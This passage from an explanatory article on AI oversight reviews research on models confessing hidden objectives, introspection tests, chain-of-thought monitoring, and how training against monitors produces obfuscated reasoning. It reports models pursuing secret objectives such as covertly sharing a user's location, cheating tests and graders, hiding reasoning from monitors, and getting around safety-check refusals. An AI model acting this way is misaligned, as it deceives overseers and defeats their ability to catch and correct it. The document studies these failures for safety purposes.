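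They then gave the model longer tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with a hidden objective in its instructions and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it had to book flights only on American Airlines, although they cost far more. Control runs had no hidden objective. Li and colleagues scored the answers by F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the model admits every hidden objective and never claims one it doesn't have. Unmodified GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.98, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. When asked further questions, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues also supplied an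 innocent cover story, the share of details revealed stayed the same in three of the four tasks.

This is strong evidence that a small amount of training can change what a model is willing to say. It is not evidence about *d*, because the model could read its objective in its instructions. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model might pursue an objective it picked up in training without being able to put it into words. The fine-tuning also made the model less likely to follow system instructions when they conflicted with the user's (61% of the time, down from 72%). The order to keep the secret was a system instruction, so some of the admissions may come from disobedience rather than honesty, though Li and colleagues doubt this is the main cause. The model pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before.

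*Split Personality Training* avoids side effects of this kind by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The developer switches the adapter off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter cannot change how the model does that work.

Li and colleagues also varied the training data to find out what made the model more honest. When they trained it only to admit false answers they had written for it, and not to produce such answers itself, it no longer revealed any details of its hidden objectives. In a second variation, they used very hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer. Training it to say that this answer was false, which was correct but apparently contrary to what the model believed, removed most of the improvement in honesty. Training it to say that the answer was true brought much of the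 improvement back. The model seems to become more honest by learning to say what it believes, even when that belief is wrong.

### Whether honesty is easier to reward than good work

A model that can trick the grader of its answers might also trick the grader of its confessions. Barak and colleagues accept that both graders are fallible but argue that honesty is still the easier way to earn the confession reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution, so it earns more reward by cheating. Suppose it also has a 50% chance of tricking the confession grader by denying that it cheated. Confessing still earns more reward if the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time, which is plausible because the model can show exactly how it cheated. The grader then has to check only one thing,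 rather than search the whole answer for problems as it would to catch a false denial.

One of OpenAI's experiments supports this. A model was trained to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weak model that was bad at counting graded the answers. The trained model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their real length. The grader caught fewer and fewer failures in the answers as training went on. But the confessions became more accurate, even with the same grader, and by the end the trained model confessed to nearly all its failures.

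However, the argument requires a true confession to be more convincing than a false denial. Miscounted words are easy to point out, but for a subtle flaw in a long proof, the false denial may be more convincing. If the grader accepted only 40% of true confessions because it couldn't follow the rest, but accepted 60% of confident denials, training would reward denial. The developer might not notice this from the rewards alone, because the grader has no independent check on whether the answer complied. A grader could also become biased towards confessions in general, and the model would then confess to faults that don't exist. In the release example, each such confession blocks a sound piece and lowers the overseer's payoff by 10.

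The argument also depends on the model knowing what it did. If a model sincerely believes that its faulty work is sound, it will say so, and a grader will reward that report if it misses the fault and penalise it if it catches the fault. Penalising a sincere report trains the model to contradict its own beliefs, which the experiment with very hard questions suggests makes it less honest elsewhere. It is therefore safest to train on faults the model knows about. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about, and they suggest that monitoring its written reasoning may catch some of these.

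They also think a confession may have an advantage over an outside monitor, because the model that writes it can draw on the same internal activity that produced the answer. Li and colleagues found some support for this. The fine-tuned model detected hidden objectives slightly less well and revealed considerably fewer details when they questioned it about unmodified GPT-4.1's work than when they questioned it about its own.

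### Whether models can observe their own internal states

In most of these experiments, anyone with access to the conversation could read the facts in its text. An overseer might also want to know why a model took a shortcut, or whether training has given it an aim that nobody wrote down. To report reliably on such things, a model needs some access to its own states that an outside observer lacks, which researchers call privileged access.

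Felix Binder and colleagues published an early test in 2024. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the two models may simply differ, in which case each could predict itself better without introspection. It therefore compared models that had almost identical knowledge. Across 21 open models without special training, a model's statements about grammar, for instance, matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model.

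In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, instead changed the model's internal states directly. He recorded a model's internal activity as it responded to a request to talk about a certain word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that represents the concept. He then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept and reported an injection before it mentioned the word. If it mentioned the word first, it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

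Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. None of Anthropic's publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they were not just pushing it towards agreement. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed. If a model detected its own faults as often as Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts, and reported every fault it detected, its report would only just reach the 20% threshold in the release example and would still have no value.

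In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer about its intentions therefore depended partly on its internal states, not only on the text. The experiment also shows that a model can sincerely claim an intention it never had.

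Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass the injection test just by noticing that something is unusual. They added trials that left the model's internal activity alone but used a prompt telling it to be obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false alarms in normal trials, but they also frequently reported injections in the new trials. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models could not reliably tell injections from manipulated prompts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model on 821 concepts. The models often detected an injection correctly but named the wrong concept, often "apple".

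A general report that something is off could still help an overseer, since she can investigate without knowing how the model detected it. She would have less reason to believe the model's account of what was wrong. The low false-alarm rates in these experiments come mostly from ordinary trials, so she would also need to know how often unusual but harmless inputs trigger the same report.

Training can also hide what a model detects. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in Lindsey's exercises. Versions trained to avoid refusals did better, though some also reported many injections that hadn't happened. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal patterns behind a model's refusals. The model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. If these were the rates for detecting faults instead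 of injections, the model's reports would be worth nothing to the overseer in the release example before the change and 3.8 per piece after it. A researcher who had measured only the 10.8% rate could have mistaken the model's unwillingness to answer for an inability to detect injections.

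## What monitors reveal, and what training against them does

A monitor does not require the AI to answer questions about itself, but it can use only what the AI produces. A change in the AI can therefore make the monitor less informative even if the monitor stays the same. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, and treats it as dependent on both the monitor and the agent.

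### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read an AI's actions, its chain of thought or its internal activations. Actions include the commands the AI runs, the files it edits and its final answers. An AI has to issue a command to delete a database, so a monitor that reads commands can catch it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without further evidence. But actions often don't reveal the AI's intent, such as whether it did badly on a test on purpose.

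A chain of thought can show why a model acted as it did. OpenAI's 2025 study tested monitors in 24 environments. In some, the researchers added a hint to a question and checked whether the monitor could tell that the hint had influenced the model's answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps the model used to solve a problem, or predict whether the model had cheated. Monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

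OpenAI also asked the models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This helped the monitors, and it helped more when they saw the new chain of thought as well as the model's reply. The models' reasoning therefore contained information that their self-reports left out.

OpenAI's explanation is that training rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and does not penalize what it writes along the way, so the model has an incentive to write down whatever helps it and none to leave anything out. A chain-of-thought monitor therefore depends on the AI putting its reasoning into words and on training not having rewarded how that reasoning looks. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports new research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something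 has gone wrong.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs. Anyone who had all of them could reconstruct the chain of thought, so they are at least as informative as the text in Blackwell's sense. In practice, nobody can interpret them that well. Developers use labelled examples to train probes that detect patterns in activations. A probe therefore mostly detects the kinds of things its examples covered, and further training of the monitored model can change the patterns the probe relies on.

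### When misconduct is rare

Serious misconduct is probably much rarer in ordinary use than faults are in the release example. Suppose that only one case in 1,000 is bad and that the overseer uses the selective monitor, with its detection rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 10%. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are bad and the monitor flags 80 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 good cases. The probability that a flagged case is bad is therefore

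$$\frac{80}{80+9{,}990}\approx 0.8\%$$

A flag still multiplies the odds by eight, as in the release example, but it now raises them only from 1:999 to 8:999.

Such a flag may be of no use to the overseer. With the payoffs of the release example, she should still release flagged pieces, because 0.8% is far below her threshold of one sixth. She should hold them only if her loss from each bad release is more than about 1,250. If the loss is more than about 45,000, she should hold everything, flagged or not. The monitor is useful to her only if the loss is between those two figures, though the loss from sabotage of an important system could well be in that range.

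To raise the chance that a flagged case is bad from 0.8% to 50% without missing more bad cases, the monitor's developer would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.08%. Another option is to pass flagged cases to further monitors, as OpenAI does. If three monitors had the original monitor's rates and made their mistakes independently, a case that all three flagged would have a 34% chance of being bad. But all three would flag only 51% of bad cases. Monitors built from similar language models probably make similar mistakes, in which case the second and third flags add less information.

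Serious flags were rare in OpenAI's test of Astra. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work, had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation, and had a monitor rate the result from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or higher, or 0.063%. A rating of 4 is for behaviour that the monitor judges to be part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, its monitor has so far given that rating only by mistake or in artificial cases designed to test it. Someone who receives a severity-4 alert should still investigate it, because missing a real one could do serious harm.

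### How much a chain of thought can reveal

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask how well any monitor could do by reading a chain of thought. Their answer uses mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning one thing changes the probabilities of another. It is zero if the two are independent. For a fact *Y* and a signal *Z*, it is

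$$I(Y;Z)=\sum_{y,z}P(y,z)\,\ln\frac{P(y\mid z)}{P(y)}$$

The fraction compares the posterior with the prior. For the selective monitor in the release example, the sum is 0.19 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A signal that removed all doubt about the work would score 0.50. The sensitive monitor scores only 0.14, although it is better for an overseer who loses 500 on each faulty release.

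In the model that Anwar and colleagues use, an AI receives a prompt *X*, writes a chain of thought *Z* and produces an output *O*. The monitor has to predict a property *Y* of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats its tests. Let *δ* be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the chain of thought, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only the prompt. Then

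$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

where the mutual information is now what the chain of thought adds to the prompt. The lower limit is Good's theorem again, with a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The upper limit means that if the chain of thought carries no information about cheating, no monitor can gain by reading it, however capable it is.

The upper limit on the gain in accuracy can be far above what a monitor achieves. When the formula is applied to the selective monitor's flag instead of the chain of thought, the limit is 62 percentage points. The actual gain is 8 points, from 80% accuracy when everything is called sound to 88% with the flag. The limit is therefore useful mainly when the mutual information is close to zero.

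Anwar and colleagues also show that a chain of thought can reveal cheating only if it reveals something about the output, since cheating is a property of the output. The converse does not hold, because a chain of thought might show which method a program will use without giving any clue about whether the program cheats.

Anwar and colleagues' model implies that a monitor able to judge the output perfectly would learn nothing more from the chain of thought. Real monitors benefit from it because, as they acknowledge, the relevant facts may be easier to extract from the reasoning than from the output. Their analysis may also not apply to properties of the AI itself, such as whether it knows it is being tested. Another such property is whether the AI aims to do badly on the test, which overseers particularly want monitors to detect.

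A real monitor is less accurate than an ideal one for two reasons. The first is what Anwar and colleagues call the information gap, which is large if the monitor can't predict from the AI's reasoning what the AI will do. The second is elicitation error, which can remain even if the monitor predicts the AI's actions exactly, because it may misclassify whether they count as cheating. The loss of accuracy relative to the ideal monitor is at most the square root of twice the sum of the two errors. A developer can reduce the information gap by adapting the monitor to samples from the watched AI, and can reduce elicitation error by using a more capable monitor or letting it reason for longer.

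For current models, Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be larger than the information gap. They cite experiments in which misleading rationalisations in the text distracted monitors. More information can therefore lead a real monitor to a worse verdict, which can't happen on average to an ideal one. Using a copy of the watched AI as the monitor removes the information gap, but an overseer who distrusts an AI also has some reason to distrust its copy.

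### Training a model to pass its monitor

A developer may want to use a monitor in training by rewarding the AI for work that the monitor does not flag. In the release example, the selective monitor flags 240 of 1,000 pieces. If the AI responds to the reward by no longer producing faulty work, the monitor flags 100 pieces, all of them false alarms. The monitor would also flag 100 pieces if the AI still produced 200 faulty ones but its reasoning had changed and the monitor's detection rate had fallen to 10%. Those 100 would consist of 20 faulty pieces and 80 sound ones.

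The AI earns the same reward for passing the monitor in both cases. Training may even favour the second, since the AI also keeps any reward it earns by passing off faulty work as good. But the two cases are very different for the overseer. In the second, the monitor is equally likely to flag faulty and sound work, so its value to her has fallen from 5.2 to 0 per piece, and she loses 1.8 per piece if she keeps releasing whatever it passes.

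Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI are usually cited for the view that training against a chain-of-thought monitor can produce obfuscation, in which a model keeps misbehaving but its reasoning no longer reveals it (*Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, 2025). Partly because of this risk, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called such monitoring a promising but possibly fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

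Anwar and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on small open-weight models, using three tasks with loopholes. In the coding task, the model was rewarded for passing two tests it could see, while a hidden third test showed whether the program really worked. In the maths task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the translation task, the model converted mathematical statements into Lean, a language for formal proofs, and the checker tested only whether the result compiled, so a meaningless statement could pass. A second language model read the prompt and the chain of thought and judged whether the first model was cheating.

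The table gives the results at the end of training. The last reward in each group, for informative reasoning, is explained below. The last column shows how often a monitor would be right if it ignored the reasoning and always gave the more common verdict.

| Task | Model rewarded for | Cheating rate | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy of a constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task | 96% | 92% | 96% |
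| Coding | Task and passing the monitor | 72% | 28% | 72% |
| Coding | Both, and informative reasoning | 12% | 89% | 88% |
| Maths | Task | 99% | 32% | 99% |
| Maths | Task and passing the monitor | 97% | 6% | 97% |
| Maths | Both, and informative reasoning | 1% | 94% | 99% |
| Lean | Task | 85% | 16% | 85% |
| Lean | Task and passing the monitor | 98% | 1% | 98% |
| Lean | Both, and informative reasoning | 26% | 51% | 74% |

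When Anwar and colleagues rewarded the models for passing the monitor, the monitor ended up wrong most of the time on all three tasks. On the Lean task, the figures imply that it flagged at most about 2% of the outputs, although the model cheated on 98%. On the coding task, the model cheated less for roughly the first 400 training steps, then cheated more again once it had learned to evade the monitor. Its final cheating rate was 72% instead of 96%, so the reward prevented some cheating, but the monitor could no longer reliably catch the rest.

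Monitor accuracy was also low on the maths and Lean tasks when the models were not rewarded for passing the monitor. Anwar and colleagues conclude that obfuscation can arise without any pressure on the chain of thought. They repeated the Lean experiment with Gemma 4 12B. During training on the task reward alone, cheating rose from 6% to 83% and monitor accuracy fell from 73% to 17%.

These accuracy figures overstate the change in the reasoning, though, because accuracy depends on how common cheating is. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right 94% of the time when 6% of outputs are cheats, and 17% of the time when 83% are. Much of the drop could therefore have occurred even if the chain of thought had stayed as informative as before. Anwar and colleagues also made cheating more likely, by fine-tuning on a few examples of it for the coding task and by giving hints in the prompt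 for the maths task, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would cheat without encouragement.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

As a remedy, Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding the AI for mutual information between its chain of thought and its output. During training, the model writes 16 chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output. For each output, the developer calculates the probability the model assigns to it given the chain of thought that preceded it, and divides this by the average probability given all 16. The extra reward is the logarithm of that ratio, adjusted for the length of the output and capped. If an output has a probability of 80% given its own chain of thought and 5% given each of the other 15, the logarithm is about 2.1. If all 16 make it equally probable, the logarithm is zero, since the reasoning made no difference to what the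 model did.

The calculation doesn't require anyone to know which outputs are cheats. For comparison, Anwar and colleagues tried a reward for leading the monitor to the correct verdict, which does require that knowledge. It reduced cheating to about 5% on the coding task, 1% on the maths task and 6% on the Lean task. But a developer who already knows which outputs are cheats can penalise them directly, and doing so reduced cheating to similar levels in the experiments.

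With the mutual-information reward, cheating fell to 12%, 1% and 26% on the three tasks, even though the models were still rewarded for passing the monitor. The monitor also became more accurate, but it did not clearly do better on any task than it would have by always giving the same verdict. The fall in cheating is better evidence that the method works, since the penalty for being flagged presumably deterred cheating only because the monitor could still detect it during training.

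A separate language model also rated, from 0 to 4, how completely each chain of thought accounted for the model's answer. Adding the extra reward to the task and monitor rewards raised this rating from 1.7 to 2.6 on the coding task and from 1.0 to 2.5 on the Lean task, but it stayed at 3.3 on the maths task. The maths model that cheated 97% of the time received almost the same rating as the one that cheated 1% of the time, so a chain of thought that looks complete may have little to do with the answer.

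A model could also try to game the new reward. Anwar and colleagues told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the reward worked and how to exploit it, and found explicit attempts to exploit it in about 1% of the model's answers. A more basic limitation is that the reward uses the watched model's own probabilities, so it would also favour reasoning that only that model can interpret. In a test designed to provoke this, one of five runs of a small model ended with such reasoning, and that model mostly failed its task.

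A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar objective as a separate stage after a model's main training. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, this recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. In models without this damage, it also improved the predictions of activation probes. So far, developers have mostly tried to protect the chain of thought by not training on it. These results suggest that they could also train for monitorability directly, although nobody has yet shown this for a model of Astra's size.

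### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In its 2025 study, OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement-learning runs and found little change, but warned that larger runs might reduce it. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The main comparison uses the tests from the 2025 study, which OpenAI has made partly public so that other developers can report the same measurements. The score multiplies a monitor's detection rate by the share of good cases it leaves unflagged. The selective monitor would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that always gives the same verdict scores 0, so the score avoids the problem with accuracy. However, it doesn't show how likely a flag is to be correct when misconduct is rare.

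By this measure, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less and left out or weakened the evidence the monitors needed. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained on two of the tests. In one of these, about health questions, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Monitors that read everything also did worse on Astra at most lengths, while those that read only actions did better on Astra, partly because its final answers acknowledged such influences more often.

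Models' ability to follow instructions about the wording of their chains of thought has also changed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of this ability as reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning would struggle to disguise it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a success rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on long chains of thought. On shorter ones, of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), OpenAI now reports 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The March study found that reinforcement learning reduced this control by more than a factor of ten, but Astra gained control as its reinforcement learning went on.

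When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required.

Training against a monitor does not seem to be the cause. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that directly grading the chain of thought created no significant pressure. However, OpenAI previously discovered that, in some training of recent models, the graders that helped determine rewards had accidentally seen chains of thought. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an independent safety research group, examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with its analysis.

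OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) points to causes of reduced monitorability that don't involve graders. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without writing out their reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own tests of unreleased models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

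Astra's architecture had already caused concern. It uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal activity through the same layers more than once and so can do more computation before writing each word. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. OpenAI is confident that the architecture did not cause the increase in control.

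The decline also makes Astra's low flag rate harder to interpret. In the simulation of employees' coding tasks, Sol received 73 ratings of severity 3 or higher and Astra 34, a fall of 53%. OpenAI judged misconduct in these tasks from the chain of thought. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor's detection rate had dropped from, say, 80% to 37%, the number of correct flags would have fallen by about as much. Tests of the models' actions suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. On cyber tasks that contained a tempting but forbidden target, Sol attacked the target in 55% of runs and Astra in none. After a safety check had refused a command, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cites results like these as its reason for releasing Astra despite the decline, though a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

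### Tasks that need written reasoning

Some researchers reply that a chain of thought will remain informative where it matters most. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next word, so for a hard enough task it must write down intermediate steps and read them back. If the misconduct is that hard, the model can't carry it out without leaving a record. Scott Emmons and colleagues made this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). According to Anwar and colleagues, the paper's experiments showed that tasks requiring written reasoning are easier to monitor.

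Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, turns the idea into a two-part argument that a developer could use to show that a model is safe. The developer first shows that the model has no dangerous abilities without a chain of thought, and then that monitoring would detect any dangerous ability that a chain of thought makes possible.

The results above are mostly compatible with this. The cheats in Anwar and colleagues' maths task needed no working, since any negative number would do. In a further experiment, they tested a task that did need working, rewarding a model with 3 billion parameters for solving simple equations while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. The model learned to mislead the monitor almost every time, but its accuracy dropped from almost 100% to about 60%. Astra's evaluations also fit, since its monitorability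 mostly recovered when it reasoned at length.

If a model can't do a task without its chain of thought, that text must carry information about the model's output. However, Anwar and colleagues prove that it need not carry information about the property the monitor is meant to detect, so Schulz's second step needs separate evidence.

The first step is becoming harder because models can do more and more without writing anything down. In the equations experiment, the smaller model lost accuracy when it misled the monitor, but a model with 7 billion parameters misled it almost completely without that loss. Astra can do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from reasoning in text. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can do this way may take people about ten times as long as the tasks earlier models could do.

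An overseer can sometimes choose a model that has to write out more of its reasoning. In its 2025 study, OpenAI found that a smaller model given more time to reason could perform nearly as well as a larger model given less, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and small loss of ability a "monitorability tax".

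## Overseers who misjudge how reliable a source is

Good's theorem assumes that an overseer knows how often a source gives each output for faulty and for sound work. Even correct measurements of a monitor can become outdated, because training the AI it watches can lower its detection rate while the monitor itself stays the same. An overseer with wrong figures still expects to gain from the source, but the theorem no longer guarantees that she will.

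### Too much trust and too little

In the release example, an overseer who believes an AI that calls all its work sound loses 2 per piece instead of earning 0. To make this mistake, she only has to think that the AI admits slightly more than 20% of its faults. If a faulty release costs 500, she has to think that the AI admits more than 92% of its faults to make the same mistake, but she then loses 92 per piece.

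With a monitor, the harm depends on how far she misjudges its reliability. Suppose she thinks she has the selective monitor, which detects 80% of faulty work and flags 10% of sound work, but her monitor's true detection rate is *d*. Out of 1,000 pieces, she releases 720 sound ones and 200(1 − *d*) faulty ones. If a faulty release again costs 50, her average payoff is 10*d* − 2.8 per piece, which is negative if *d* is below 28%.

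| True detection rate | Payoff if she believes it is 80% | Payoff if she knows the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 28% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.8 | 0 |

If the monitor's true detection rate is 50%, the overseer is badly wrong about it, but she releases the same pieces she would if she knew the true rate. A false belief harms her results only when it changes a decision. Mistakes about false alarms matter less in this example. If the monitor does detect 80% of faults, she gains by trusting it unless it flags more than 75% of sound work.

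If she instead trusted the selective monitor too little, believing that it detected only 20% of faults, she would put the chance of a fault in an unflagged piece at 18%, hold everything and earn 0 instead of 5.2. She would miss out on a gain but be no worse off than without the monitor. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for choices between two actions in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. If new evidence moves a person's estimate in the right direction but not far enough, it changes her decision only where a full update would too.

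An overseer can also be unsure which source an output came from without believing anything false. Suppose half the outputs she sees come from a perfect monitor and half from one that flips a coin, and a faulty release costs 500. If she can see which monitor produced each output, she acts on the perfect monitor's outputs, holds the other pieces and earns 4 per piece. If she knows only that half come from each, she holds everything and earns 0. But if she believes they all come from the perfect monitor, she releases 600 sound and 50 faulty pieces per 1,000 and loses 19 per piece.

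Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, study people who know the mix of sources but not which one produced each signal. They show that with two possible states and two possible signals, such a person learns more slowly than someone who knows each signal's source, but can make up for it with more data. This requires that the average source be at least somewhat informative and that no source tend to point the wrong way.

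### Counting one piece of evidence twice

An overseer can know the exact error rates of two sources and still be wrong about how the sources relate to each other. Suppose the loss from a faulty release is 500, so she should release a piece only if the odds that it is sound are at least 50 to 1. Before she sees any signal, the odds are 4 to 1. The selective monitor leaves 90% of sound work and 20% of faulty work unflagged, so a clear result multiplies the odds by 4.5, to 18 to 1. She holds the piece because the odds are still below 50 to 1.

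Now a second monitor with the same error rates also clears the piece. If the two monitors make their mistakes independently, the odds rise to 81 to 1 and she should release it. Releasing only the pieces that both monitors clear would give her an average payoff of about 2.5 per piece submitted. But if the second monitor only copies the first one's output, the odds are still 18 to 1. An overseer who treats the copy as independent evidence releases 720 sound and 40 faulty pieces per 1,000 submitted. She gains 7,200 and loses 20,000, so her average payoff is −12.8 per piece submitted instead of 0.

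The second monitor doesn't have to be a complete copy to do harm. Suppose it copies the first monitor's output on a random share *c* of pieces and judges the rest independently. If she releases whatever both monitors clear, her average payoff per piece is

$$2.48-15.28\,c$$

This is negative once *c* exceeds about 16%. If the loss from a faulty release is only 50, the same mistake does no harm, because one clear result is enough for her to release a piece and one flag is enough for her to hold it.

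Self-reports and monitors can share an error when both draw on the same written reasoning. Suppose an AI misreads a test log and writes in its chain of thought that all tests passed. A monitor reads the chain of thought and finds nothing suspicious. The AI's final report summarises the same reasoning and repeats that all tests passed. The overseer then sees a clear monitor result and a clean self-report, both based on the same misreading.

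An overseer who wants to know what the self-report adds needs to know how often the AI admits faults that the monitor misses. The overall share of faults it admits can be misleading. For example, if the AI admits 160 of 200 faults and the monitor flags the same 160, the self-report reveals none of the 40 faults the monitor missed. The overseer would probably learn more from a source that doesn't depend on the AI's reasoning, such as a fresh run of the tests.

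Double counting can also make her too sure of a flag. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's verdict is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their mistakes are independent, it is 83.1%. But if the AI has learned to repeat the doctor's judgement, the chance is still 6.5% when both flag the patient.

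### How much overlap makes advice harmful

Amin and colleagues also calculate how much overlap a person can ignore before an AI's advice makes her worse off. In their model, she estimates a quantity, and her loss is the square of her error. She and the AI each average equally reliable cues, and the overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's cues that she already has. She knows how accurate each average is but treats the two as independent.

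Let *τ*₀, *τ*ₕ and *τ*ₐ be the precision (one divided by the variance) of her prior, her own average and the AI's average, and let *T* be their sum. Her expected loss with the AI's advice is

$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_a}{T^2}$$

The first term above is what her loss would be if the two averages were independent, and the second is the loss the overlap adds. Without the advice, her loss is 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ). Amin and colleagues show that the advice always helps if she already has less than half of the AI's cues. If she has more than half, it helps only if *τ*ₐ is greater than (2*λ* − 1)(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ), so advice from a weak AI does harm.

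For example, an overseer might have ten cues and the AI five, four of which she also has. Her prior is as precise as the average of her cues, and both precisions are scaled to 1. With her cues alone, her expected loss is 0.500. Combining her average with the AI's optimally would lower it to 0.493, but she treats the two as independent, which raises it to 0.528. If she still shared four-fifths of the AI's cues, the AI would need more than 12 cues for its advice to help her.

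Amin and colleagues prove more generally, for squared error and some related measures, that the benefit a person gets from advice equals the benefit of using it perfectly minus a penalty for misusing it. Here the benefit of perfect use is 0.007 and the penalty is 0.035, so the advice does more harm than good. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) similarly works out which combinations of capability and overlap make AI assistance helpful or harmful, and when the AI should decide alone.

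In Amin and colleagues' model, a capable enough AI always does better alone than with a person who keeps double counting. That conclusion depends on the AI reporting its information honestly, so it is a poor argument for letting an AI approve its own work.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether experts make such mistakes. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, an image classifier, used only the X-ray to estimate the probability of each condition. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

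The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

The AI's predictions had no average effect because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also helped when the radiologist would have been unsure without them, and did harm when the radiologist would have been confident that the condition was absent.

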